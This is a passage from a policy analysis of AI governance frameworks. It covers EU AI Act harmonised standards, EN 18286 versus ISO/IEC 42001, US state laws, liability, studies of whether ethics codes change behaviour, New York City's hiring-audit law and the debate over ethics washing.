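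1. The Commission sends the standards bodies a request, which they may refuse.
2. A joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the standard. Commission officials attend as observers and explain the law, but they don't vote or draft.
3. CEN and CENELEC open the draft to public comment through their national members.
4. The members vote on the final text, and CEN and CENELEC publish it.
5. The Commission compares the standard with the Act and with its own request. Its checklist asks, for example, whether the text leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether other people could reproduce the tests.
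6. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. It calls this citation, and only then does the standard become a harmonised standard that gives a presumption of compliance.
7. The European Parliament or a member state can object afterwards, and the Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard covers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) therefore requires each standard to include an Annex Z, which matches its clauses to the Act and lists any gaps. A company that follows a standard on quality management can presume that its procedures comply with Article 17, but it still needs other evidence that its sepsis alert is accurate enough for Article 15. An authority can also rebut the presumption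 by showing that the company has broken the law.

Standards matter even more to providers of biometric systems. In the other areas in Annex III, such as benefits and employment, providers assess their own systems whether or not a standard exists. A provider of a biometric system can do so only if it has applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise it has to pay an outside body to assess the system.

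### Missed deadlines and the 2026 amendment

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission makes its first request, with a deadline of April 2025 |
| 23 June 2025 | It replaces the request and sets a new deadline of 31 August 2025 |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286, on quality management |
| 24 July 2026 | The Official Journal publishes Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which postpones the high-risk rules |
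| 14 October 2026 | EN 18286 becomes the first harmonised standard under the Act |
| 28 February 2027 | The Commission's request expires |
| 2 December 2027 | The high-risk rules begin to apply to the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | They begin to apply to products, such as medical devices |

The standards bodies missed both deadlines. The second gave them only ten weeks, although they had already reported significant delays in September 2024. When Commission officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, they found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together.

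The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026 for Annex III and August 2027 for products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed them by 16 and 12 months respectively, and its recitals cite the late standards as one of the reasons. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026, although the European Parliament gives its adoption date as 29 May. It appeared in the Official Journal nine days before the Annex III rules had been due to apply.

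The Act never made its duties conditional on standards, so the legislators could have kept the old dates and let providers use their own evidence. Large companies could probably have managed that, but a small one might have spent heavily on procedures that a later standard made obsolete. However, the delay means that other people, such as a family whose benefits depend on a chatbot's draft, will wait 16 months longer for the protection of these rules.

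The amendment also changed some of the rules. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they must take measures to support that understanding. All small and medium-sized providers may now use a simplified form of quality management that was previously limited to the very smallest. Where a product law already gives people the same level of protection as the Act, the Commission can limit the overlapping requirements. This may benefit the maker of a sepsis alert, who must also comply with medical device law.

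The AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this was strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The Digital Omnibus on AI extends this permission, with the same safeguards, to deployers and to other AI systems. A benefits office that wants to compare error rates between ethnic groups now has a clearer legal basis for doing so. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks all the additions and deletions in the text of the Act.

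#### The standards still in draft

In October 2026 the European Parliament's researchers described every standard except EN 18286 as still under development. Two of the most important drafts are prEN 18228 and prEN 18229 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). The first is on risk management and corresponds to Article 9. The second is a trustworthiness framework that deals with matters in Articles 12 to 15, including logging, human oversight and accuracy. A provider will therefore learn much more about what its system has to do from these drafts than from EN 18286.

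The standards still being drafted may not arrive in time. SIST (2026), the Slovenian standards body, lists a draft of EN 18286 dated October 2025, so that standard took about a year to go from public draft to citation. At the same pace, a draft ready for comment in autumn 2026 would gain legal effect in autumn 2027, leaving providers weeks to adapt before 2 December 2027. The request under which the standards bodies are working will have expired by then, unless the Commission renews it.

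As a fallback, Article 41 lets the Commission write its own "common specifications", which give the same presumption. In February 2026 the Commission was not planning any, but it said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards fell short. Guidance would help providers understand the law but would not give them the presumption.

### EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001

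CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the first standard as requirements and guidance for organisations in any sector that provide AI systems. The standard took legal effect through Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to the digital regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert (2026).

Many companies had already adopted a different standard, ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It sets requirements for how organisations manage the AI they develop, provide or use, and auditors can certify organisations against it. Both standards call for policies, assigned responsibilities, records and regular reviews, so a company might expect its ISO certificate to satisfy Article 17.

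Following ISO/IEC 42001 is not enough by itself to show compliance with the EU AI Act. The European Commission examined the standard and ruled it unsuitable for that purpose because of "foundational differences" in how the two texts define risk and what their management systems are for. According to *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a newsletter post about the draft, the Commission's AI Office had indicated by May 2024 that the ISO standard did not fully match the Act.

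| | EN 18286 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended users | Providers of AI systems | Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI |
| Main purpose | Complying with the AI Act | Managing AI responsibly in line with the organisation's objectives |
| Risk | Follows the Act: the probability of harm combined with its severity | The effect of uncertainty, which can be good or bad |
| Presumption of compliance with Article 17 | Yes, since October 2026 | No |

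Which definition of risk a company uses can change its decisions. Suppose the vendor of a benefits chatbot has time to fix only one of two problems before launch. A slow interface may cost the vendor a €2 million contract, and a fault in how the chatbot handles irregular incomes will lead to about 30 wrong refusals a year, few of which anyone will trace to the software. A company that ranks risks by their effect on its own objectives may fix the interface. Under the Act's definition, the fault ranks higher because a lost contract does not harm anyone's health, safety or rights.

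ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an organisation to assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society, and a conscientious company would find the refusals that way. But the organisation has more freedom to decide what to do about them. It can also leave out the standard's suggested controls if it records a justification, whereas Article 17 of the EU AI Act lists thirteen matters that a provider's procedures must cover, from testing to reporting serious incidents.

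An ISO certificate is still useful, because a company that has one already keeps many of the records it needs, and customers outside Europe may ask for the certificate. But to claim the presumption of conformity, the company has to compare its procedures with EN 18286 clause by clause and fill the gaps.

A buyer cannot tell from either standard whether a particular product works. A company can follow an excellent procedure for setting a sepsis alert's threshold, record every step, and still choose a poor threshold.

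### Who writes the standards, and who can read them

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about the AI standards. It argued that the Act protects fundamental rights but leaves crucial terms open, so standards will settle much of what those terms mean in practice. The group believes that a few large companies dominate the private committees that write the standards. It also objected that the public cannot read the committees' minutes or find out whom the experts work for, and has to pay for the finished text.

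Suppose a committee of engineers drafted a standard on bias that let providers comply by testing for differences between men and women and between age groups. Tests for ethnicity would be optional because few companies hold the data, which the committee might see as a technical concession. A provider could then skip the test most likely to reveal that its benefits chatbot treats families from ethnic minorities unfairly, and still claim the presumption of conformity.

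#### The price of the text

The national standards bodies that belong to CEN and CENELEC sell the standards and depend partly on the income. DIN (2026), the German body, listed the draft of EN 18286 from €149.80. If standards on all ten subjects in the Commission's request cost about the same, a full set would cost around €1,500, excluding any other standards they refer to. A medical device company would hardly notice that expense, but a charity that advises benefit claimants might.

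Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have weakened this part of the objection. In 2016 the Court held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law, even though private bodies write it. The case was a dispute between James Elliott Construction, an Irish builder, and the supplier of stone that had swollen and cracked a youth centre in Dublin. The Commission later refused to give two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, free copies of four harmonised standards, mainly on toy safety. On 5 March 2024 the Court ruled that an overriding public interest justified disclosure, because people need to be able to find out what the law requires of them and of others.

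Anyone can therefore ask the Commission for a copy of EN 18286 now that the Official Journal has cited it. Asking is slower than opening a web page and does not give the right to republish the text, but nobody should have to pay just to read a harmonised standard.

The ruling is much less helpful to people who want to influence a standard. The Commission's view is that a draft is not yet law, so the public interest that the Court recognised does not apply. It also says it must refuse access to preparatory documents because disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. That may be legally right, but it means people's right to read a standard is strongest after the committee has finished writing it.

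#### The reply from the standards bodies

CEN and CENELEC point out that every draft goes through a public enquiry and then a vote by their national members. They say they have done more than usual for AI, with a website, an online discussion group and a newsletter on inclusiveness that had about 500 subscribers. However, their rules keep working documents inside the organisations. Some national bodies let people read drafts for free during the enquiry, which partly answers the complaint about price.

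Standards bodies can also name participants from outside industry. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits ANEC, which represents consumers, with contributing to EN 18286 from the beginning. An association of small businesses leads the working group that drafted it, and a trade union confederation leads the committee's work on inclusiveness. The EU funds some of this work. Its grants for work on all kinds of standards average €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for the trade unions.

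The Commission also defends industry's role, arguing that standards need technical expertise and that companies are their main users. In a 2025 survey of the committee's working groups, more than half of the experts were independent or came from civil society, public authorities or academia.

That figure is fairly weak evidence against domination. The survey's results are on a platform that outsiders cannot access. "Independent" experts can include consultants, whose clients may be technology companies. A headcount also doesn't measure influence, since a company can pay someone to attend every meeting for three years, while a small charity may send a volunteer when it can. The Commission acknowledges that the length of the process and the cost of taking part are obstacles for consumer, environmental and workers' groups.

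Corporate Europe Observatory wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission replied that experts in those groups must have no conflict of interest, which would exclude every company that makes AI systems. This is a good reason not to copy all of the rules, but it doesn't justify keeping affiliations secret, because a committee can publish each expert's employer or client without excluding anyone. The Commission also said that disclosing the composition or documents of CEN and CENELEC's groups could affect the two bodies' business model. This concern is easier to understand for documents, which they sell, than for a list of employers.

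#### The Ombudsman's decision

In a letter of 30 April 2026, the Ombudsman, Anjinho (2026), asked to discuss whether the Commission has legal means to require more openness from the standards bodies. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), her decision of 25 November found no maladministration, although the headline of the 27 November announcement, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), could suggest otherwise. She concluded that the Commission holds the standards bodies to account, reviews the substance of their work before approving it, and is trying to involve civil society more. She encouraged it to use the means it has to make their procedures more transparent, and added several suggestions, which the Commission does not have to follow.

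The decision seems to treat the Commission fairly, since the Commission cannot simply rewrite the rules of private organisations, but it leaves the complaint about secrecy largely intact. In its review, the Commission can identify a standard that contradicts the Act. But where the Act allows several answers, as it does on how much bias is tolerable, the Commission may find all of them consistent with the Act. EN 18286 was a relatively easy case because it mostly concerns a company's procedures. The drafts on bias, accuracy and human oversight will bear more directly on rights.

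The standards may also avoid those questions. The Commission has asked for rules that make providers "select, declare, and reliably measure" accuracy, and for figures specific to a type of system only where justified. If the committees write mainly about methods, they will decide less about people's rights than the critics fear, but providers will keep setting most of the limits themselves.

### Texas and Colorado

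American states have mostly used a defence instead of a presumption. This has a precedent in computer security, where a 2018 Ohio law gives a company a defence against some data-breach lawsuits if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, House Bill 149, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It prohibits a short list of practices, including developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it. Before suing, the attorney general must give the company 60 days to correct the violation. A company that discovers a violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework for managing AI risk.

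The Texas defence gives companies less reason to follow NIST than it may appear to. It also covers a company that discovers a violation through testing, through a complaint or by following a state agency's guidelines, none of which requires a NIST framework. The law also requires intent, which a difference in results between groups does not prove by itself. If a lender's model rejects twice as many qualified applicants from one ethnic group as from another and nobody intended this, the lender has probably not violated the law, whether or not it follows NIST.

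Colorado's AI Act of 2024, Senate Bill 24-205, would have given frameworks more weight. It required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, intentional or not. A company would have had a defence only if it discovered and corrected a violation and otherwise complied with NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or with an equivalent. Complying with ISO/IEC 42001, which the European Commission found unsuitable for Article 17, would therefore have helped a company qualify for this defence in Colorado.

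The defence in Colorado's Act never took effect. The legislature first postponed the Act from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with Senate Bill 26-189, a narrower law on automated decisions that is due to apply from 1 January 2027. The new law relies mainly on notices, explanations and human review, and seems to contain no comparable defence. As of December 2026, a company can use the Texas defence, but neither version of Colorado's law applies yet.

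The Texas law refers to the "most recent version" of NIST's profile, which keeps the law up to date but gives NIST some influence over it. If NIST rewrites the profile to match version 2.0 of its framework, the conditions of the Texas defence will change without a vote in Texas. A company could lose part of its protection by following last year's edition, or no longer have to consider a harm that the White House wanted NIST to delete. The European method is slower but avoids this, because the Commission cites a particular edition of a standard and must decide again before citing the next one.

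### Contracts and courts

Governments can give a framework force without legislating by refusing to use or buy systems that don't follow it. Memorandum M-25-21 does this for the US government's own high-impact AI. A city can do the same by requiring bidders for a benefits chatbot to document how they meet outcomes the city selects from NIST's framework.

A government can make a framework binding quickly by writing it into a contract, and it can ask for exactly what it needs. The requirement can end just as quickly, because a new budget director can replace a memorandum without asking Congress. The people affected also depend on the buyer to enforce the conditions. If a vendor skips the promised tests and a family loses its benefits, the city that bought the system can demand its money back, but the family is not a party to the contract and usually can't sue under it.

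Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, and a framework can serve as evidence of what reasonable care involves. American courts do not treat such evidence as conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm after missing weather warnings because they had no working radios. Few tugs carried reliable radios at the time, but the court still held the owners liable. Likewise, a hospital that followed the same framework as every other hospital could still be found negligent.

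Learned Hand, the judge in that case, later expressed this comparison as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is careless if the cost of the precaution, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm it would prevent, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. Suppose a monthly review of missed sepsis cases costs $30,000 a year and has a one-in-fifty chance each year of preventing a death, and a court values that loss at $3 million. Then *P* × *L* is $60,000, twice the cost of the review, so leaving it out looks careless. Courts rarely calculate so literally, and a framework that recommends monitoring doesn't provide these figures. But the recommendation makes it hard for the hospital to argue that nobody had thought of the precaution.

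A framework can also be used as evidence against a company that adopts it. If a hospital announces that it follows NIST's framework and then skips the monitoring, a lawyer for a patient's family can use the framework to show what the hospital knew it should do. The Federal Trade Commission may also take action against a company that advertises compliance without practising it, for deceiving its customers. Some lawyers may therefore advise clients to promise less, which protects the client but makes the framework less useful to everyone else.

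In Europe, following a harmonised standard does not settle a private lawsuit. In the *James Elliott* case, the Court of Justice held that the presumption attached to the standard did not decide whether the stone in dispute was fit for sale under Irish contract law. By the same reasoning, a company could comply with EN 18286 and still owe damages for a faulty sepsis alert.

Breaching the AI Act may have more legal effect than complying with it. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, a patient harmed by an alert that fails Article 15 of the Act could probably rely on this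 presumption. The directive covers injury, damaged property and destroyed data, but not lost income on its own, so a family that wrongly lost its benefits could not use it.

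## Whether frameworks change what is built

Legal penalties give companies a reason to follow a framework, but they don't prove that systems such as sepsis alerts improve as a result. Debates about whether frameworks work often treat four claims as one, though each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| People know the framework | Tests or surveys of the people who design systems | They may recognise the name but remember none of the content |
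| Organisations adopt it | Policies, contracts or certificates that refer to it | Announcing adoption costs nothing |
| They follow it | Inspection of their records and systems by an outsider | Organisations choose what outsiders see |
| Their systems get better | A comparison of errors or harm with and without it | Careful organisations may adopt it more often, and would have done well anyway |

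The last claim is the hardest to establish, because organizations that adopt a framework may already have been doing better than those that don't. Suppose ten hospitals adopt a handbook for sepsis alerts, and a year later their alerts miss 10% of cases, compared with 16% at ten hospitals that didn't adopt it. If the figures a year earlier were 11% and 17%, both groups improved by one percentage point and the handbook probably made no difference.

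Counting incidents can mislead even more. A hospital that logs faults carefully, as the handbook advises, might record 30 of its 40 faults, while another records 5 of its 60. The first hospital has fewer faults but appears six times as dangerous. In a fairer test, researchers would randomly choose which hospitals got the handbook first, and the same outside team would count missed cases at every hospital.

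### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argued that the resemblance between AI frameworks and medical ethics was misleading. By 2019, many frameworks had settled on principles much like the four classic principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. The resemblance seemed promising because the medical principles have influenced how doctors work.

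1. Broad principles have influenced medicine because it has common aims and duties to patients, a long professional history with settled norms, proven methods for putting principles into practice, and legal and professional accountability.
2. AI development lacks all of these.
3. So agreement on similar principles gives little reason to expect similar success in AI.

Premise 2 has aged unevenly.

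Doctors and patients broadly want the same thing, and doctors have a legal duty to act in their patients' interests. A company that builds a benefits chatbot still owes its main duty to its shareholders, and its customer is the benefits office, not the applicant. Mittelstadt wrote that the principles-based approach could count as a success if it led to a unified body of regulation that gave developers similar duties to the people affected. The EU's AI Act perhaps half meets that condition. It is a general law and draws on the expert group's principles, but it doesn't require companies to put applicants' interests first.

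A shared aim may matter less than Mittelstadt thought. Aircraft manufacturers also have shareholders, and their customers are airlines, not passengers. Aviation has still turned a general commitment to safety into detailed requirements, because an authority can refuse to certify an aircraft. Mittelstadt answers the objection that hospitals and drug companies also need money in a similar way, and argues that strict regulation protects their patients. On that reasoning, the lack of a shared aim is a serious problem mainly where accountability is weak.

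**Professional norms.** Medicine developed its codes over centuries and revised some after atrocities. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, for example, followed Nazi experiments on prisoners. Software engineers in most countries need no licence, so a professional body that expels a member can't stop them working. Mittelstadt suggested licensing the developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with facial recognition for the police. The EU chose to regulate products and companies instead, so the contrast with medicine still mostly holds. It is weaker for people who build medical devices or aircraft systems, since they work within older professions.

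Mittelstadt asked for methods with evidence that they work. Much more guidance exists now than in 2019, including the six-stage AMLAS method, the device regulators' ten principles and the first harmonised standard under the AI Act. But published examples of AMLAS show only that teams can use it, not that their systems are safer than those built without it.

He also pointed out that agreement on a principle does not justify the requirements somebody derives from it, and no method can remove this problem. Everyone on a hospital's team may agree that a sepsis alert should be fair, but they still need a separate argument for allowing a gap of five percentage points between groups of patients instead of two.

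The law has changed most on accountability. In 2019, AI developers faced few legal consequences outside areas such as data protection. The AI Act now sets duties for high-risk systems, and the EU's revised product liability rules cover software. But the high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so authorities have not yet enforced them.

The conclusion in Mittelstadt's title is modest, since hardly anyone claims that principles alone guarantee anything. A comparison with medicine isn't enough to support the stronger conclusion that principles make little difference in practice, because medicine and AI development differ in many ways and the comparison can't show which differences matter. Mittelstadt also cites more direct evidence from a meta-analysis of research on professional behaviour, which found that the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical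 conduct. Codes made a difference only when organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture.

### An experiment with a code of ethics

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018), a study that Mittelstadt cites, tested 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience. The ACM, a large association of computing professionals, was revising its code that year.

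Each participant imagined joining a company as lead developer. The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards, while the other read that it rested on the ACM code and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text. All participants then decided what they would do in 11 situations, most of them adapted from questions programmers had posted online.

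The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among either students or professionals. In one situation, a developer could take confidential data home on a personal hard drive or stay late at the office. Among professionals, 84% chose to stay late, both in the group that had seen the code (41 of 49) and in the group that hadn't (47 of 56).

The study could easily have missed a modest effect. With about 50 professionals in each group, a real difference of ten percentage points in one decision would be statistically significant only about one time in six, and less often after the researchers' correction for multiple tests. In one question about intellectual property, 71% of professionals who saw the code chose the first option, compared with 50% of the others. That difference isn't good evidence of an effect, because one or two gaps of about that size can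 arise by chance among 22 comparisons, but the study doesn't rule out an effect either.

The experiment also compared a code with a general statement about ethics, rather than with nothing. Reading a code once is different from working for years in a company that enforces it. McNamara and colleagues note that in several similar studies outside software, people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code, while other studies found no effect. So the experiment gives good reason to doubt that publishing a framework by itself changes decisions, but it didn't test frameworks that come with inspections or penalties.

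Nineteen of the students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to cut their emissions only during official tests. None of the 19 said they would write similar software, while some of the other students said they would. The students who mentioned the scandal may have differed in other ways, such as already being more interested in ethics. Still, this side finding suggests that a handbook that describes what happened after a missed sepsis case may influence designers more than one that tells them to avoid harm.

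### What practitioners say they need

A designer who knows a framework still needs time, permission and a method to follow it. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) asked 48 practitioners at 12 technology companies what obstacles they faced. The researchers interviewed 14 people, drafted a fairness checklist, and revised it over 27 workshops.

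Most work on fairness depended on individuals who cared about it. Engineers sometimes noticed a problem by chance and fixed it among themselves. Those who raised concerns risked a reputation for slowing everyone down, and one described having to be "this annoying squeaky wheel". Another said, "I get paid to go fast." Teams that tracked revenue, speed and user numbers after launch usually didn't track fairness, even if they had checked it before launch.

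The practitioners thought a checklist could help by making such checks part of the job. A junior designer who asked for a fairness test would then be following company procedure rather than obstructing a launch. The practitioners wanted the items to come up at points where their teams already paused, with examples and templates included. Many existing checklists were organised by principle, so a team would have had to work out when to deal with each item.

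They also worried that teams would complete a checklist superficially, and some feared that numerical thresholds would be easy to game. The second worry seems to conflict with the case for testable limits. If a team's bonus depends on keeping the gap between groups under five points, someone may keep redefining the groups until the gap meets that limit. The team can prevent this by setting both the groups and the limit before testing.

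These findings concern what practitioners wanted, and Madaio and colleagues did not measure whether the checklist improved any product. They recruited mostly through mailing lists, social media and personal contacts, so people interested in fairness were probably more likely to take part. *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, a later study by Madaio, Chen and colleagues, looked at how practitioners adapt such a checklist to their own work, because general-purpose checklists can lack the detail a particular team needs.

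#### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

More recent interviews suggest organisations often adopt AI before they have rules for it. Bosch and colleagues spoke to 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026. One, at a national government ministry, reported that 94% of its staff used generative AI every day while the ministry was still writing its policies. Another, at a company that makes crew-planning software for airlines, said AI now generated 22% of its production code. Each account comes from a single organisation describing itself, so these examples illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

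The same interviews are a reason to be cautious about surveys that reduce adoption to a yes or a score. Bosch and colleagues had earlier ranked organisations on a five-level scale, but dropped it because it hid too much. For example, a company may strictly limit what its AI can do but have few people who can check its output, or the reverse. The researchers argue that safeguards should match the authority an organisation gives its AI, so oversight that suits a tool that suggests code could be reckless for one that installs it.

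Official records avoid some of these problems. The finding that few AI medical devices have change control plans, for example, didn't rely on manufacturers' descriptions of themselves. But these plans are optional, and a device without one may still be safe.

Figures from companies that sell audits, certificates or compliance software may be accurate, but they are weak evidence unless the company explains whom it asked and how it chose them. These companies gain if potential customers believe that their competitors have already complied, or that regulators are about to act.

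### New York City's hiring law

Outsiders can study adoption in New York City because the city requires employers to publish evidence. Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Mayuga (2025), then head of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, told the city council that an employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and tell applicants about the tool.

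For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for these documents about five months after the law took effect. The students found 18 audit reports (5%) and 13 notices (3%). According to Consumer Reports' *NYC Algorithmic Transparency Law is Falling Short of Its Goals*, they spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, and the researchers then asked employers to correct any errors. Among the 267 employers that had open jobs in the city at the time, the students found 14 audits and 12 notices, which are nearly the same rates. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a separate count of 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

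The study doesn't show that 95% of employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Suppose two banks buy the same software to score job applicants. One needs an audit because it gives the score 40% of the weight and an interview 30%, while the other doesn't because it gives each 35%. Each bank decides for itself whether the law applies, and outsiders can't see how it weighs the score.

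An employer without a published audit may therefore have no such software, may have decided that the law doesn't cover it, or may be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", in which researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

The published audits are also hard to interpret. They report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 20% of men and 15% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Employers commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of discrimination. Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8, which might suggest the tools were fair.

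Selective publication could produce the same result. Suppose 100 employers audit their tools and 50 find a ratio below 0.8. If only ten employers publish their audits, all with good results, every published audit will look reassuring although half of the tools failed. Employers have a reason to withhold poor results. The law sets fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuous violation, while publishing a poor result could help applicants bring a much larger discrimination claim.

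The law doesn't require a tool to reach any particular ratio. An employer can comply fully by publishing a ratio of 0.6 and changing nothing, although other discrimination laws still apply. So even full compliance would not show that hiring had become fairer.

#### The state's audit of enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement of the law. The review covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller found enforcement "ineffective", partly because the department handled complaints badly and its checks on employers were inaccurate.

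The comptroller's announcement, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the department had trouble identifying violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted audits. The students had much the same difficulty. AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* reports that the department had found one problem among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations in the same group. To confirm those violations, the auditors too would need to know how each company used its software. DCI sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but the main criticism came from a public auditor with no such interest.

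Relying on complaints to enforce this kind of law was probably a mistake, because an applicant who doesn't know that software rejected her won't know to complain. The department has since promised to look for violations more actively. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, expects the department's enforcement in general to become more aggressive under a new commissioner with more money and staff. If the number of published audits rises sharply while the law stays the same, that will be fairly good evidence that weak enforcement had been the problem.

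The city has had similar trouble with its own systems. In August 2026 the comptroller found that the city had only partly carried out recommendations from 2023 on how its agencies should use AI (McDonough, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance*, Route Fifty, 2026). The city relies on agencies to report their own tools (McDonough, 2026). A city spokesperson replied that the latest annual report listed a record number of tools, but the increase could mean either that agencies had become more open or that they had bought more software.

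### Ethics washing

Some critics think that frameworks change little because their sponsors never wanted change. They call this "ethics washing", but they use the term in two ways. Amugongo and colleagues apply it to organisations that claim to be ethical without changing what they do. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger uses it to describe companies taking part in debates about ethics to delay or prevent laws.

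Metzinger based his charge on his time in the EU's expert group, where, by his account, industry representatives had the phrase "red lines" removed from the 2019 guidelines. *No red lines*, by Klöver and Fanta, reports that Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who worked on algorithms for the retailer Zalando, held several workshops and proposed limits on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automatic facial recognition, and AI that conceals that it is AI. The word "non-negotiable" also disappeared from the text. Companies and their associations held 26 of the 52 seats in the group.

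Ursula Pachl, who represented a European consumer organisation in the group, supported this account. She said the head of Digitaleurope, a technology lobby, had worked to remove the phrase; the lobbyist declined to comment. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, shared Metzinger's disappointment, but he had helped write some of the rejected text, so he wasn't a neutral observer.

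The claim that industry softened the text seems well supported, but not every deletion came from industry. A section on long-term risks, such as AI that escapes human control, was also removed after two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave the group if it stayed. They apparently thought such risks were unrealistic. A committee that needs broad agreement will tend to drop whatever an influential member strongly opposes, even if no one is trying to delay a law.

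It is harder to prove that the guidelines delayed legislation. The group stopped discussing legislation in November 2018 because it feared that the guidelines would be late, and Klöver and Fanta remark that this suited companies that wanted no new laws. However, the group was due to make recommendations on regulation by June 2019, so the pause itself delayed the work by months rather than years. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. Without the guidelines, it might have done so sooner, but it might also have had less idea of what to put in it.

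Like Ryan, Metzinger thought that software can't be trustworthy. In extracts published in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *“Ethics washing” made in Europe*, he also warned that a reliable system would help an unethical company or government do harm more effectively. For example, if a benefits chatbot perfectly applies an unjust rule, a framework that tests only the chatbot will approve it.

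#### Replies to the charge

One reply comes from Metzinger himself, who called the guidelines the best document of their kind in the world. Earlier codes had mostly just named values, but the guidelines also recommended, for example, that developers assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before building it. He wanted the guidelines to lead to binding law, and they largely did, since the AI Act turned many of the seven requirements into legal duties.

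The AI Act also restored some of the lost red lines. TU Wien, a university in Vienna, cites the Act and a Council of Europe convention as examples of human rights concerns becoming concrete prohibitions. The Act addresses three of the four limits that Metzinger and Bergmann proposed. It bans some kinds of social scoring, restricts live facial recognition by police in public places, and generally requires chatbots to make clear that they are not human. It does not address the fourth, autonomous weapons, because it excludes military systems.

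The prohibitions in the law count against the idea that softening the guidelines prevented firm rules. But they don't show that the guidelines produced those rules, since the guidelines had left the red lines out. The group's ethicists didn't feel that anyone had followed their advice. When the Commission published its plans for regulation in 2020, Metzinger and Coeckelbergh wrote in *Und was ist mit der Ethik?* that they found some good ideas in the plans but were disappointed overall, and their article raised the question of whether the ethicists had been a fig leaf.

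Another reply is that a shared vocabulary is useful even when nobody enforces it. Morley and colleagues (2019), in *From What to How*, argue that people from different fields would find it harder to design AI together without a common set of principles. They call the agreement fragile, however, because the sets of principles differ in wording and have gaps. A nurse and a programmer who both know that "robustness" is on the list have a reason to discuss late blood results, though they still need to find out whether they mean the same thing by the word.

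Published principles also give a company's own staff a standard to test systems against. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji et al., 2020) proposes that internal auditors check whether a system meets the company's principles before launch. Because these auditors work for the company, it can ignore their findings or keep them secret. But if published, their reports would help outsiders distinguish ethics washing from a sincere attempt that failed. If a vendor has promised fair treatment and its auditors find that its benefits chatbot gets 30% of claims from people with irregular incomes wrong, the vendor has to fix the fault, delay the launch, or go ahead with a record that it knew.
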